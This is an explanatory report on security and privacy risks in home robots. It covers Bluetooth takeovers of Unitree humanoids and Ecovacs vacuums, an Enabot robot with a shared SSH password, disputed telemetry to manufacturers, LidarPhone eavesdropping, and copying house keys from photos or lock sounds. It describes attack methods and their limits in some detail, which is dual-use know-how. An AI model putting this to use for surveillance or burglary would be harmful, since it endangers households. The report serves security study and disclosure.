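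Sources differ on whether Unitree has released firmware that fixes the robot's security flaws. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that a fixed version existed. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether any public version contained them. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a "machine uprising"* states that the first updates were already out.

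Modern Robotics & A.I. published the latest and most specific account in December 2026. It wrote that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked this himself. The earlier reports are consistent with this if Unitree did not clearly label the release as a security fix. Owners have good reason to install the update, but nobody independent has confirmed that it works.

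### What "wormable" has been shown to mean

Researchers called both UniPwn and UniBLEed wormable, but the evidence for this is thinner than the word suggests.

Makris and Finisterre reasoned that a compromised Unitree robot could use UniPwn to attack the next one, since the attack needs only a BLE radio. AHA! describes how an attacker might capture one robot and walk it towards others. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of flaws in robot dogs, describes the attack more cautiously, as one that "could potentially become wormable". GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in another vulnerability catalogue, marks the flaw as not automatable, perhaps because the attacker has to start nearby. According to Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), robot-to-robot spread was demonstrated on stage at a Shanghai conference in late 2025, where a spoken command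 took over a G1.

Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread using two G1 robots in one room. After he compromised one, it automatically attacked the other. *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), in the newsletter Novel Bits, describes the attack as spreading "indefinitely", but Laflamme tested only a single step from one robot to the next. Unitree's cloud fix stopped the version he demonstrated from working, because a compromised robot can no longer get the next robot's key from Unitree's servers.

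A worm also needs another vulnerable robot within range. According to Humanoid.guide, about three quarters of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025 went to academic and research buyers or independent developers. A worm could spread through a laboratory with a dozen G1s, but a family that owns one probably has no neighbour with another. Robot vacuums are much more common, and a block of flats may contain many of the same make. A Bluetooth flaw that let a worm spread between vacuums of a popular make would therefore endanger households more than either Unitree attack.

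### Ecovacs vacuums and the ABC's demonstration

Dennis Giese, a longtime robot vacuum researcher, found a serious Bluetooth flaw in Ecovacs vacuums and lawn mowers. TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you* names Braelynn Luedtke and Chris Anderson as his collaborators. According to SoS-VO's *Ecovacs Home Robots Can Be Hacked to Spy on Their Owners*, the flaw let anyone with a phone take over a robot from up to 450 feet (about 137 metres) away. The robot's authentication evidently did not distinguish the owner's phone from a stranger's. According to TechSpot, the attacker could then connect to the robot over the internet.

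The Australian broadcaster ABC tested this in 2024 on Sean Kelly's Deebot X2, then Ecovacs's flagship model, with his consent. According to Notebookcheck, the vacuum was in a fourth-floor office and the reporter Julian Fell stood in a park outside. Fell used software that Giese had prepared. Fell (2024) reports in *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* that the team silently took photos of Kelly without entering the building.

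PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* (2024) reports that the ABC also gained access to the microphone and that the attack was carried out from more than 100 metres away. The test confirms that the attack worked on an ordinary customer's vacuum, but it involved only one, so it does not show how often the attack would succeed through several walls.

According to Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*, Giese told Ecovacs about the flaw in December 2023, and it had still not been fixed when the ABC carried out its test months later. In August 2024, Ecovacs told TechCrunch that such attacks were "extremely rare in typical user environments" and required specialised hacking tools, and that users did not need to "worry excessively".

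Both claims have some merit, but neither is very reassuring. The attack did require special software, which Giese had to write, but a reporter who was not a hacker could then use it with a phone. The attack may well have been rare, since an attacker has to come near each home. For the same reason, the hijackings of Ecovacs vacuums in American homes in May 2024, in which strangers shouted abuse through the speakers, probably did not begin over Bluetooth.

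The company changed its position after the ABC's investigation. It promised an update for the X2 in November 2024, according to PC Gamer and Digital Reviews (2024). The promise covered only that model, but Giese and his colleagues had found weaknesses in several vacuums and in lawn mowers. It is unclear which of the others received a fix.

### Enabot's Ebo Air

An attacker on the home Wi-Fi may be able to get into a robot even if its Bluetooth link is secure. Enabot's Ebo Air, a small camera robot that entertains children and pets, had such a flaw. The British consumer organisation Which? reports in *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* that the security laboratory Modux found it on Which?'s behalf.

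The Ebo Air ran SSH, a service for logging in to a computer over a network, and every unit had the same default administrator password. An attacker already on the home Wi-Fi could log in, drive the robot, watch and record through its camera, and talk to the family. The owner would have seen no sign of this.

Which? argues that getting onto the Wi-Fi "wouldn't be hard" because router security is often poor. That is probably too pessimistic for a home with a long password and a recent router, though visitors and former flatmates often have the password. Modux believed an attacker could eventually have gained access from anywhere on the internet, but did not manage this in its tests.

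Modux also found that a factory reset left the home's Wi-Fi password on the Ebo Air. Someone who bought the robot second-hand could have recovered the password and might have known the seller's address.

Enabot fixed both problems. It switched off the SSH service, which the robot did not use. The service's shared password had put the camera in every Ebo Air at risk.

### How far radio range limits an attacker

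Bluetooth range depends on walls, the power of both radios and the attacker's antenna, so published figures are only rough guides. Humanoid.guide gives a range of about 30 metres for UniPwn, compared with the 450 feet (about 140 metres) reported for Ecovacs. Even at 30 metres, an attacker could be in the street outside many houses, or in a flat above or below.

Someone using a Bluetooth attack has to travel to each target or live near it, which still protects most people. Azdoufal, by contrast, found about 7,000 Romos from his desk. Neighbours, former partners and burglars who have picked out a house are therefore more plausible Bluetooth attackers than a criminal group abroad.

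But an attacker may need to be near the robot only once. The Ecovacs attack began over Bluetooth and could continue over the internet, and a program hidden in a Unitree robot's start-up routine could keep sending data after the attacker had left. A passer-by could in principle gain access in a few minutes and watch the house for months.

Only the transmitting device has to be within Bluetooth range, so an attacker abroad could in principle attack the vacuum through the Bluetooth radio of a hacked laptop in the same home. None of the researchers demonstrated this, and an attacker who already controls the family laptop may have little reason to attack the vacuum too, except to get a camera that can move.

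### From the robot to the rest of the home network

A home router keeps most outsiders out but does much less to separate the devices inside from each other. A printer, a network drive or an old security camera may accept connections from anything on the same Wi-Fi, including a compromised robot. The robot is also a good place for an attacker to hide, because it stays switched on and owners rarely inspect it.

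An attacker with root access could use the robot to search the network for other devices and try default passwords or known flaws on them. AHA! mentions using compromised Unitree robots as a base for further attacks. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), the founder of Alias Robotics, argues in the security assessment *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1 can be used for cyberattacks as well as surveillance.

How much an attacker would gain in a typical home depends on the other devices on the network. An up-to-date phone or laptop is difficult to break into from the same network, and encryption protects most of what it sends to websites. Cheap cameras and neglected network drives are easier targets. Someone nearby can also use the Wi-Fi password stored on the robot to join the network with their own computer, even after the owner has thrown the robot away.

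An attacker already on the local network can also use that access to take control of a robot, as with the Ebo Air and the G1 EDU's network flaw. Malicious software on a family computer could therefore gain access to a moving camera.

Putting the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network makes it harder for an attacker to move between the robot and other devices in the home, in either direction. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree owners should use isolated networks and disable Bluetooth. A separate network alone would not have stopped UniPwn or UniBLEed, which used Bluetooth, and Laflamme could make the G1 leave its assigned Wi-Fi and join his own. Disabling Bluetooth blocks that route, but Mayoral-Vilches said "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real," which may be beyond most owners.

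## What the cameras, microphones and maps reveal

An intruder who gets into a home robot, whether through the maker's servers or over Bluetooth, can use whatever its sensors collect. Some of that data is obviously private, such as live video of a bedroom, and data that looks harmless can reveal private details when combined with the rest.

### What each kind of data shows

A camera shows who is in the house, what they own and what they are doing, though its view depends on its height. A robot vacuum films from a few centimetres above the floor, so it captures legs, bags, toys and anyone lying on the carpet. A humanoid as tall as NEO has a view down onto desks and worktops, where people leave letters, medicine and keys. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the Unitree G1's camera delivers full high-definition video at 15 frames per second. That is probably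 sharp enough to read a letter at close range.

A microphone also picks up people the camera cannot see, and it can catch names, travel plans and card numbers read out over the phone. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the G1's voice program captures sound continuously and passes it to other programs inside the robot. Ecovacs has gathered voice recordings, photos and videos inside customers' homes to train its AI models, according to an ABC report quoted in *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*.

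A robot's noise can also reveal what it is doing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on AI-driven robots, describes an experiment in which a nearby smartphone recorded a robot's motors and software identified the robot's movements from the recording. This could expose a confidential factory process, but in a home, a neighbour would learn little more than that the vacuum is running.

A floor plan shows the rooms, the doors and often the furniture. *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (Sami, Dai and colleagues, 2020) includes a map from a Xiaomi Roborock vacuum in which the four legs of a desk are visible. If the owner has named the rooms in the app, the map may also show where a child sleeps. The layout alone is less useful to a burglar than it may seem, because homes in the same block often share a layout and estate agents publish many floor plans. According to *What your robot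 vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, the latest vacuums also record what is in the home and learn to recognise the pets.

A cleaning history lists when the robot ran, for how long and in which rooms. A few weeks of entries show the household's routine, because many owners schedule cleaning for when they are out.

A home's IP address gives a rough location, usually the town or district and sometimes the wrong one. Los Alamos Daily Post's *Catch Of The Week* lists this among the data that vacuums like the DJI Romo can share. A stored Wi-Fi password helps only someone close enough to join the network. The network's name can reveal more, because public databases match many Wi-Fi names to places on a map.

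### Working out when a home is empty

Cleaning history, video and audio are much stronger evidence that nobody is home when combined than when taken separately. A vacuum may run at ten in the morning while someone works upstairs, and a silent microphone may mean that everyone is asleep. But if the vacuum runs every weekday at ten, and the camera and microphone detect nobody during several of those runs, the house is probably empty at that hour. A vacuum that normally runs daily but has sat on its dock for a week suggests that the household is on holiday.

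A burglar also needs the address, which most of the server flaws did not directly reveal. The Yarbo mowers were an exception because they reported exact GPS positions. With a vacuum, the intruder would need another clue, such as an unusual Wi-Fi name or a parcel label in view of the camera.

A neighbour already knows the address and can see that the car has gone and the curtains are shut, so access to the robot would mainly make them more certain that nobody is home. It would make the most difference to a stranger who manages to identify the house, since that person could check from another city whether anyone is in.

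### Hearing speech with a laser

Many robot vacuums have LiDAR but no microphone. In 2020, Sami and colleagues showed that the laser can partly replace a microphone, in an attack they called LidarPhone.

Sound makes nearby objects vibrate slightly. A LiDAR sensor shines an infrared laser at an object and measures the light that comes back, and the vibrations change the strength of that light. Laser microphones, an old spying tool, work in a similar way, but they usually point at a window, which reflects the beam strongly if someone lines it up by hand. A vacuum's LiDAR can use only the weak, scattered reflections from duller surfaces such as bins and boxes, so its signal is much fainter.

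The LiDAR sensor on the Roborock S5 turns five times a second and takes about 360 readings per turn, so it normally measures any one spot only five times a second. The researchers stopped it turning so that all 1,800 readings a second came from the same spot. They estimate that intelligible speech needs at least 5,000 readings a second, so a listener could not have followed a conversation from the recording. Instead, they trained a neural network to recognise a short list of sounds, mainly the digits from zero to nine.

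In the main test, a computer speaker played recorded digits at 70 decibels, somewhat louder than normal conversation, while the robot aimed its laser at a translucent bag in a bin 20 cm from the speaker. The network identified 91% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of ten people was speaking with 67.5% accuracy. In a separate test with a television soundbar, 20 seconds of theme music was enough to identify which of ten American news programmes was playing with more than 90% accuracy.

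The accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed the set-up:

| Test with spoken digits at 70 decibels | Digits identified |
|---|---|
| Laser aimed at a glossy plastic bag, the best object | 92% |
| Translucent bin bag, subwoofer on the floor (main test) | 91% |
| Laser aimed at the subwoofer itself | 69% |
| Translucent bin bag, subwoofer on the desk | 63% |
| Translucent bin bag, no subwoofer | 57% |
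| Laser aimed at glossy cardboard, the worst object | 48% |

Even 91% accuracy per digit is not very good for recovering a long number. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 16 digits of a payment card right is about 22% in the main test and roughly 1 in 8,000 without a subwoofer. An attacker who heard the number twice would do better.

The attack has other limits. The attacker needs control of the robot, and to recognise spoken digits, the researchers assume the attacker also has recordings of the target to train on. The team added a small circuit to the vacuum to keep the laser on while the sensor stood still. They believe altered firmware could do the same, but did not build it. All the speech came from loudspeakers, so the results apply to the remote speaker on a video call, not to people talking face to face.

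The robot can listen from its dock without moving or making any noise, as long as its laser has a clear line to a suitable object. The robot's map helps the attacker find one. Sami and colleagues suggest that makers fit a hardware lock that turns off the laser whenever the sensor stops spinning.

Later researchers have tried other sensors. *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) uses millimetre-wave radar to eavesdrop on in-person conversations, and *WaLi* (2025) investigates whether pressure sensors in ventilation systems can capture speech. Neither uses a robot vacuum. Most intruders would now have an easier option, because vacuums such as the Romo have a microphone.

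### What the Unitree G1 sent to its maker

People other than intruders also receive a robot's data. On 9 September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of telemetry from a Unitree G1. Because the robot encrypts these messages, he intercepted them inside its computer just before encryption to read them.

The robot sent status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each. Besides the battery, joint and program data in CIIRC's summary, they included temperatures, the robot's orientation, and its processor and memory use. It was set to send one report every 300 seconds. It connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically if the link broke.

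Mayoral-Vilches gives data rates of 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. These cannot be averages, because he counted only 187,378 bytes sent to the first server in ten minutes and 27,301 to the second, or about 2.5 and 0.4 *kilobits* per second. The higher figures may be speeds during short bursts.

The difference matters because one megabit per second is enough for video, while even a heavily compressed phone call usually takes several kilobits per second. The two connections therefore did not carry live video or continuous sound during those ten minutes, though they could have carried text or a still picture. Two or three status reports total less than 14 kilobytes, so most of the data sent to the first server was something else, unless the robot reported more often than its settings specified.

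The G1 also kept a connection open to a third server for its chat service and contained software for streaming video through Amazon's cloud. *Cybersecurity AI*, the shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, says the chat connection could carry transcripts of conversations but does not show that it did.

#### What the researchers inferred

Mayoral-Vilches found more than 40 active data streams inside the robot, including sound, video and LiDAR scans. According to the shorter paper, the robot does not encrypt these streams on the local network, so anyone on that network could collect them. This serious weakness is separate from the sending of recordings to China.

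The summary of the longer study nevertheless lists audio and visual data among the data the G1 transmits. The shorter paper says that the "limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this", and IEEE Spectrum wrote that the data "could potentially include" sound and images. Recorded Future (2026) omits this caveat and says researchers have "demonstrated" covert transmission of audio and video to China.

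The claims about intent are weaker still. Mayoral-Vilches calls the robot a trojan horse and argues that its fixed server addresses, encrypted settings and self-restarting programs suggest it was designed for covert collection. A maker that wanted to keep its robots updated and its software secret might well make the same choices. Earlier in the study, he praises the encryption as security engineering that protects Unitree's intellectual property and users' data, and gives the robot a B+. He also has a commercial interest, since his company develops the kind of AI security software the study recommends.

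His complaint about consent is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He found no privacy policy, no request for permission and no way to opt out. He concludes that this breaches European and Californian privacy law, though that is his interpretation, not a court ruling.

Unitree disputed much of this in a September 2025 statement. According to Pandaily, the company says a connected robot sends only basic data, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region, and that it does not collect private data without consent. "Health status" is a reasonable term for battery temperatures but a loose one for joint positions and a list of running programs. Mayoral-Vilches places both servers in China. The robot's settings list one server for China and another for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account but does not show where the second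 server is or who can read its data. Unitree was still giving the Singapore explanation in June 2026, according to Gameblog's *Le robot humanoïde de Nvidia pourrait envoyer vos données en Chine* (2026).

Sabah's *Çin malı robot köpek casus çıktı* (2026) reports that Benn Jordan, in a later test, also found his Unitree robot dog sending encrypted data to servers in China. Encrypted traffic shows where data goes and how much is sent, but not what it contains, so the test adds less than the headline suggests.

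### The Feroot teardown

In the other test, Ivan Tsarynny, chief executive of the security company Feroot, bought a Unitree humanoid called Ed and took it apart. The American broadcaster ABC News showed him with the robot on 21 May 2026. According to his company's account, *Ivan Tsarynny on ABC News* (Tsarynny, 2026), he said that the robot was "sending information—what it's seeing, what it's recording—back to the manufacturer".

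This claim goes further than the G1 measurements, and Feroot's account has much less evidence for it, with no data volumes, server locations or examples of intercepted messages. Taking a robot apart reveals its cameras, microphones and radios, but only a study of its traffic can show what it sends. Tsarynny may still be right about robots that use a cloud AI model, because the owner's words have to leave the robot to reach the model.

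Feroot sells security products, and its page about the broadcast ends by inviting readers to book a sales demonstration. This commercial interest is a reason to want the data behind its claim, though it does not make the claim false. Tsarynny also told ABC News that the problems were solvable. Unitree did not answer the broadcaster's questions about what data Ed collects or how the company uses it.

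### Whether lights, chimes and PINs warn anyone

People at home can rarely tell from a robot's behaviour that someone is watching through it. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 gave no light or sound when it recorded or transmitted. The Ebo Air and Sean Kelly's Deebot gave no warning either.

A laptop maker can wire a small light to the camera's power supply so that the light comes on whenever the camera does. On a robot that navigates by camera, this light would stay on during every clean and would not show whether a person was watching. The robot needs a separate signal for streaming. Because software has to control that signal, an intruder with root access can keep it off. A chime has the same weakness, because it is usually a sound file that the intruder can delete or replace with silence.

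The light rings on 1X's NEO are a sensible way to show when staff are connected, but an intruder could switch them off if the robot's ordinary software controls them.

A viewing PIN can keep intruders out even when nobody is near the robot, but only if the robot or server withholds video without it. If the app alone checks the PIN, an intruder can get around it by using a different program. Azdoufal could skip the Romo's PIN, so it evidently did not protect the video stream itself.

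Lights and chimes also work only if someone is home to notice them, and a burglar checking whether a house is empty is most interested in the times when nobody is. LidarPhone would be hard to notice even for someone in the room, because the laser is infrared and a vacuum sitting still on its dock looks normal.

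## Copying a house key from images or sound

A home robot's camera may film a house key on a worktop, on a hook or in someone's hand. A sharp enough picture is all anyone needs to copy the key, because the lock responds only to the shape of the key's edge. Researchers in California showed this with photographs in 2008, and a group in Singapore later tried to recover the same shape from the sound of a key sliding into a lock. Most of the equipment the two groups used was much better suited to the task than a robot vacuum.

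### How a lock reads a key

Most front doors have a pin-tumbler lock, a design that has changed little since Linus Yale Jr. invented it in 1861. The lock has a fixed shell around a metal cylinder called the plug, which contains the keyhole and moves the bolt when it turns. A row of small holes, usually five or six, runs from the shell into the plug. Each hole holds two pins, one on top of the other, and a spring that pushes them towards the key.

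Without a key, the upper pins sit partly in the shell and partly in the plug, so the plug cannot turn. When a key goes in, each cut along its edge lifts one pair of pins. A cut of the right depth lines up the joint between its two pins with the shear line, the boundary between plug and shell. A single wrong cut leaves a pin across this line and keeps the plug from turning.

The lock therefore checks only how deeply the key is cut at five or six fixed places. Manufacturers use between seven and ten possible depths, according to *Listen to Your Key* (Ramesh, Ramprasad and Han, 2020). A locksmith can write the whole key as a short row of digits, such as 39359, called its bitting. In Scientific American's *Showcasing Your Life Online?*, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says that a five-digit number holds all the information in a standard key.

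A key with five cuts, each at one of seven depths, has 7^5 = 16,807 possible codes, not many more than the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. A Schlage key, one of the two most common types in American homes, has ten depths, which gives 100,000 codes in theory. But a very deep cut next to a very shallow one would remove part of it, so the manufacturer rules out such pairs. This and similar rules leave 75,066 usable codes, according to *Acoustics to the Rescue* (Ramesh, Xiao and colleagues, 2021).

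A burglar could not try even 16,807 codes, because each one would need its own key, cut and carried to the door. The weakness is that the code, which Savage calls "a secret that you show in public", is visible whenever the key is.

### Sneakey

Locksmiths could read a key by eye long before software could, and some offered to cut one from a customer's emailed photograph. In a better-known case, Ross Kinard used a public photo to copy, by hand, the small key that secured the printer in a Diebold voting machine. In *Reconsidering Physical Key Secrecy*, Laxton, Wang and Savage (2008) set out to show that someone without a locksmith's skill could use their program, Sneakey, to copy a key from a photo taken far away.

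Photographs usually show a key at an angle and at an unknown scale, so Sneakey first corrects for both. The user identifies the make of key and marks some recognisable points on the photograph. The program then stretches the picture until those points match the same points on a measured reference key, so that distances in the picture correspond to known distances in millimetres. The user marks the bottom of each cut, and the program matches its depth to the nearest one in the manufacturer's published list.

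Sneakey may guess wrong when a cut seems to fall between two depths. It therefore considers two depths for each of the two most doubtful cuts and offers the four resulting codes in order of likelihood. A burglar would cut up to four keys and try them at the door. The researchers chose four because trying that many keys seemed unlikely to cause alarm, but they admit that the choice was arbitrary.

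An assistant cut ten test keys of each type to random codes and hid the codes from the researchers. The team photographed both types with a 2-megapixel phone from about 6 inches (15 cm). For the longer distances they used only Kwikset keys, the other common American type. They placed these on a café table and photographed them through a small telescope. The telescope set-up weighed 16 pounds and cost under $2,000.

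| Test (ten keys each) | Right on first guess | Within two | Within three | Within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 6 inches, Kwikset | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Phone, 6 inches, Schlage | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Telescope, 35 feet, Kwikset | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Telescope, 65 feet, Kwikset | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Telescope, 100 feet, Kwikset | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

With a sample of only ten keys, ten successes would not be surprising even if the true success rate were about 75%. The conditions were also favourable, since the keys lay still and faced the camera. Schlage keys were harder to copy because their cut depths are closer together.

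In a separate test, the team photographed keys from a foot away and tilted them by up to 60 degrees. Sneakey's accuracy usually fell as the tilt increased, and for one direction of tilt it dropped sharply between 30 and 45 degrees. Turning the cut edge towards the camera reduced accuracy only slightly and in one case improved it.

In the best-known test, the researchers photographed keys on the café table from the roof of their four-storey building, 195 feet (59 metres) away. Wind shook the telescope, so they took about 40 photographs and picked the sharpest. They had time for only two keys. Sneakey found the code of one within three guesses but could not decode the other.

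UC San Diego (2008) used the successful picture to publicise the work. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) wrote in *Duplicating Physical Keys from Photographs (Sneakey)* that researchers "photographed keys from 200 feet away and then made working copies". This overstates the rooftop test, which produced one correct code from two keys. The results at 100 feet are much stronger, though they come from only ten keys of the easier type.

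According to the paper, the team found several hundred photographs on Flickr that seemed sharp enough to copy keys from, but did not copy the keys because they saw no ethical way to check the copies. Scientific American overstated this, writing that the researchers had duplicated keys from images on the web.

For a patient burglar, copying a key is better than picking the lock. Laxton and colleagues point out that picking leaves telltale marks and looks suspicious, whereas a person using a working key looks like a resident. The burglar can also reuse the copy, but still has to know which door it fits and go there.

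Sneakey relied on a person to mark the photograph because its automatic edge detection made too many errors. At least two later projects aimed to do more from a single photograph. *DeepKey* (2019) worked towards having software handle every stage of copying, and a 2021 paper in *IEEE Access* used a database to help reconstruct a key in three dimensions and print it. Better software makes the attack easier for an unskilled person, but the attack still needs a picture detailed enough to distinguish one cut depth from the next.

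### Two robots and a set of keys

A year after Sneakey, Denning, Matuszek and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to get such a picture with household robots. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009) reports their tests of three models then on sale, each costing about $250 to $350.

The WowWee Rovio was a camera on wheels with a microphone and a speaker, sold to adults who wanted to check on their homes or visit relatives remotely. It sent its login details, sound and video without encryption in every mode tested, so anyone who could intercept its traffic could watch the video and learn the owner's password. The owner's account had no password by default, and even after the owner set one, the video stream did not require it.

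The Erector Spykee was a toy "spy" robot for children with a camera, microphone and speaker. When the user connected from inside the home, it sent login details and video unencrypted. Connections from outside the home were encrypted, but neither end verified the other's identity. The researchers put their own computer between the two ends and impersonated each to the other, which gave them the login details, sound and video. The robot chimed when someone logged in, but an intruder could quickly turn the volume down.

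The WowWee RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid robot with gripping hands and an infrared remote control like a television's. It had a camera for tracking objects but could not send pictures.

To confirm that the lack of encryption mattered, the team recorded the wireless traffic of the Rovio and the Spykee, then rebuilt and played the video. An attacker usually needed to be near the home or already on its network. Denning and colleagues concede that well-secured home Wi-Fi would have prevented most of these attacks. They still counted the robots as vulnerable because many owners set up their Wi-Fi badly and a neighbour would have plenty of time to break into it.

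None of the three robots could easily have photographed a key on its own. The Rovio had a camera that an attacker could watch, but it had no hands, and keys on a low table might be out of its view. The RoboSapien could pick things up from the floor or from about 50 cm above it, but a remote operator could not have seen what it was doing. The researchers therefore used the two together, steering the RoboSapien through an infrared repeater, which relays remote-control signals, and watching it through the Rovio's camera. The RoboSapien picked up a set of keys and held them in front of the Rovio, which filmed them.

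The researchers, citing Laxton and colleagues, wrote that an attacker could use such a picture to copy the key, but they did not decode it or cut a copy. They also did not report how many pixels the key covered, so it is unclear whether Sneakey could have read it.

The RoboSapien could not let a burglar in by itself either, because its grip was too weak to open the door. It could grasp the doorknob and lift a 250-gram object, but it usually needed several attempts to pick anything up and failed to light a match.

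The infrared repeater makes the scenario less plausible, because someone has to plant it in the home beforehand, and that person could simply photograph the keys with a phone. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead use a hacked home computer with an infrared port, though they did not test this. An attacker who controlled a modern humanoid's computer would not need a repeater, because they would control both its cameras and its hands.

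Denning and colleagues were more interested in the risk of combining robots than in the key. A manufacturer might check its own robot carefully and find it harmless, without knowing what other robots the customer owns. The researchers recommended that designers ask whether a thief could use the robot to unlock a door or open a window, and whether it becomes more dangerous alongside other devices. Their experiment with the key was a laboratory demonstration using their own equipment.

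### What a robot's camera can resolve

Reading a key from a picture requires enough pixels to tell one cut depth from the next. Neighbouring depths are 0.381 mm apart on a Schlage key and nearly 0.6 mm apart on a Kwikset key.

A robot camera with a full HD picture, 1,920 pixels wide, and a 90-degree view would capture a strip one metre wide at a distance of half a metre, so each pixel would cover 1,000 mm ÷ 1,920 = 0.52 mm. At a quarter of a metre, each pixel would cover 0.26 mm. The table compares these figures with those for the telescope in the Sneakey tests, which are calculated from its focal length and the size of its camera's pixels.

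| Camera and distance to the key | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels per Schlage step | Pixels per Kwikset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneakey telescope, 100 feet | 0.03 mm | 11 | 17 |
| Sneakey telescope, 195 feet | 0.07 mm | 6 | 9 |
| Robot camera, 10 cm | 0.10 mm | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Robot camera, 25 cm | 0.26 mm | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Robot camera, 50 cm | 0.52 mm | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Robot camera, 1 metre | 1.04 mm | 0.4 | 0.6 |

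In an ordinary robot camera's image of a Schlage key half a metre away, neighbouring depths differ by less than one pixel, which makes them very hard to tell apart. At a quarter of a metre, they differ by one or two pixels. The telescope on the roof had about nine pixels per depth step and still failed on one of two keys, partly because of the wind. At either distance, the robot camera captures a key far less sharply than a telescope does from 100 feet away.

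Software can often locate a clean, high-contrast edge to within a fraction of a pixel, so pixel size is not an absolute limit. Laxton and colleagues also suggested combining several video frames into one sharper image, and a robot that stays in the home could collect many frames. But video compression removes fine detail, and homes are often dim. A lens with a view wider than 90 degrees would also spread the same pixels over a larger area.

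Even a poor picture of a key can narrow down the possible codes. If an attacker could read each of five cuts to within one depth either way, at most 3^5 = 243 codes would remain, down from 75,066. That would still be too many keys for a burglar to try at a front door.

#### A vacuum at floor level

A robot vacuum is a poor tool for copying keys because people keep them in pockets, on hooks or on tables, well above its camera. It might see a key in the hand of someone coming home, but the hand would be moving and often about a metre away, where one pixel covers more than two depth steps on a Schlage key.

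A key dropped on the floor is closer, but the camera sees it at a very shallow angle. If the camera is 8 cm up and the key lies 25 cm in front of it, the key's flat face appears squashed to about a third of its true height. That is a tilt of roughly 70 degrees, more than the Sneakey team tested. A pet-monitoring robot has the same problem unless it can raise its camera or the owner puts the robot on a table.

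#### A humanoid holding the keys

A humanoid could largely overcome the obstacles of distance, angle and movement, because it sees worktops from above and could pick up a key, turn it flat towards the camera and hold it still. The main remaining limit would be focus, because many robots' navigation cameras are set for objects across a room and may blur anything 10 cm away.

An intruder might be able to get images of a key without moving the robot's hands. If the owner asks the robot to find the keys, its cameras film them at close range, and the recording may stay on the maker's servers. Anyone who could view the recording later would see the key in the same detail.

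Nobody appears to have published a test of this with a current humanoid, so the sharpness of the picture can only be estimated. An intruder who already controls the robot may not need a copied key, because the robot might be able to open the door itself. A copy would mainly help someone who wanted to return later, when the robot was switched off or the owner had regained control of it.

### Listening to a key

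A key makes a series of clicks as it slides into a lock. The metal between each pair of cuts rises to a ridge, which lifts each pin it passes under and then lets it drop with a click. Because each ridge passes under several pins on its way in, a six-pin lock can produce 21 clicks and a five-pin lock 15.

The position of a ridge depends on the depths of the cuts on either side of it. If the key moves at a steady speed, an attacker can use the time between clicks to work out the distances between ridges. These distances show how the depths of neighbouring cuts compare, but not the depths themselves. Many keys could share the same pattern of differences, though the manufacturer's limits rule out some of them, leaving a short list of candidates.

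Ramesh, Ramprasad and Han, at the National University of Singapore, built SpiKey, an attack that uses this principle. The attacker walks past with a smartphone while the victim unlocks the door. In a simulation based on real recordings, SpiKey reduced more than 330,000 possible keys to three in the most frequent case, which is not the average. Those 330,000 keys are only part of the 586,584 valid codes for that type of key.

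SpiKey also assumes that the key enters at constant speed, which people rarely manage. Communications of the ACM (2020) said SpiKey revealed a "major vulnerability" in the keys that millions of people use. Schneier, in *Determining Key Shape from Sound*, called the technique "not yet very accurate or practical" but possible under ideal conditions.

The Singapore group's follow-up, Keynergy, supports Schneier's judgment. Several types of microphone, placed at various distances, recorded more than 3,600 insertions of 75 different keys. The program combined several insertions by the same person to even out changes in speed. Even so, sound alone ruled out only about 75% of the possible keys on average. For a five-cut Schlage key, that would leave nearly 19,000 codes.

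Keynergy then added video of the victim holding the key. A moving key is too blurred in video for Sneakey's method, but blurred pictures from several angles can still rule out many codes. Using both sound and video, Keynergy cut the list to fewer than ten possible codes for six of the 75 keys (8%). For the other 69, a burglar would have had to bring at least ten keys, and in some cases probably far more.

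The attacker in the Keynergy study also has to know where the door is and what make of lock it has, record the same person several times, and film the key. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using a phone in a lift or hallway, a microphone hidden in a plant pot, or a directional microphone and a telephoto camera some metres away. About 79% of Schlage codes produce click patterns in clearly separate groups, which makes those keys more vulnerable.

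In some respects a home robot fits this description well. It may have both a camera and a microphone, and it could record the same people coming home every day for months. But they unlock the door from outside, so the door would muffle the clicks for a robot indoors.

The robot's microphone may be unsuitable too. SpiKey uses only sound above 15 kHz because lower frequencies contain too much background noise. Systems built for speech often record at 16,000 samples a second, so they capture nothing above 8 kHz. A robot that hears spoken commands well could therefore miss the sound SpiKey needs. A doorbell camera, which sits on the outside of the door and faces the person holding the key, would be better placed to record it than any indoor device.

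### Locks and habits that resist copying

A lock maker can make the uncut key, or blank, hard to buy by patenting the shape of the grooves along the blade, which must fit the keyhole, and supplying blanks only to approved locksmiths. The Sneakey team was less likely to produce a usable copy when it could not obtain the right blank. But the restriction does not hide the code, and Laxton and colleagues note that special milling machines can make restricted blanks on demand. Cheap 3D printers have probably weakened the protection further.

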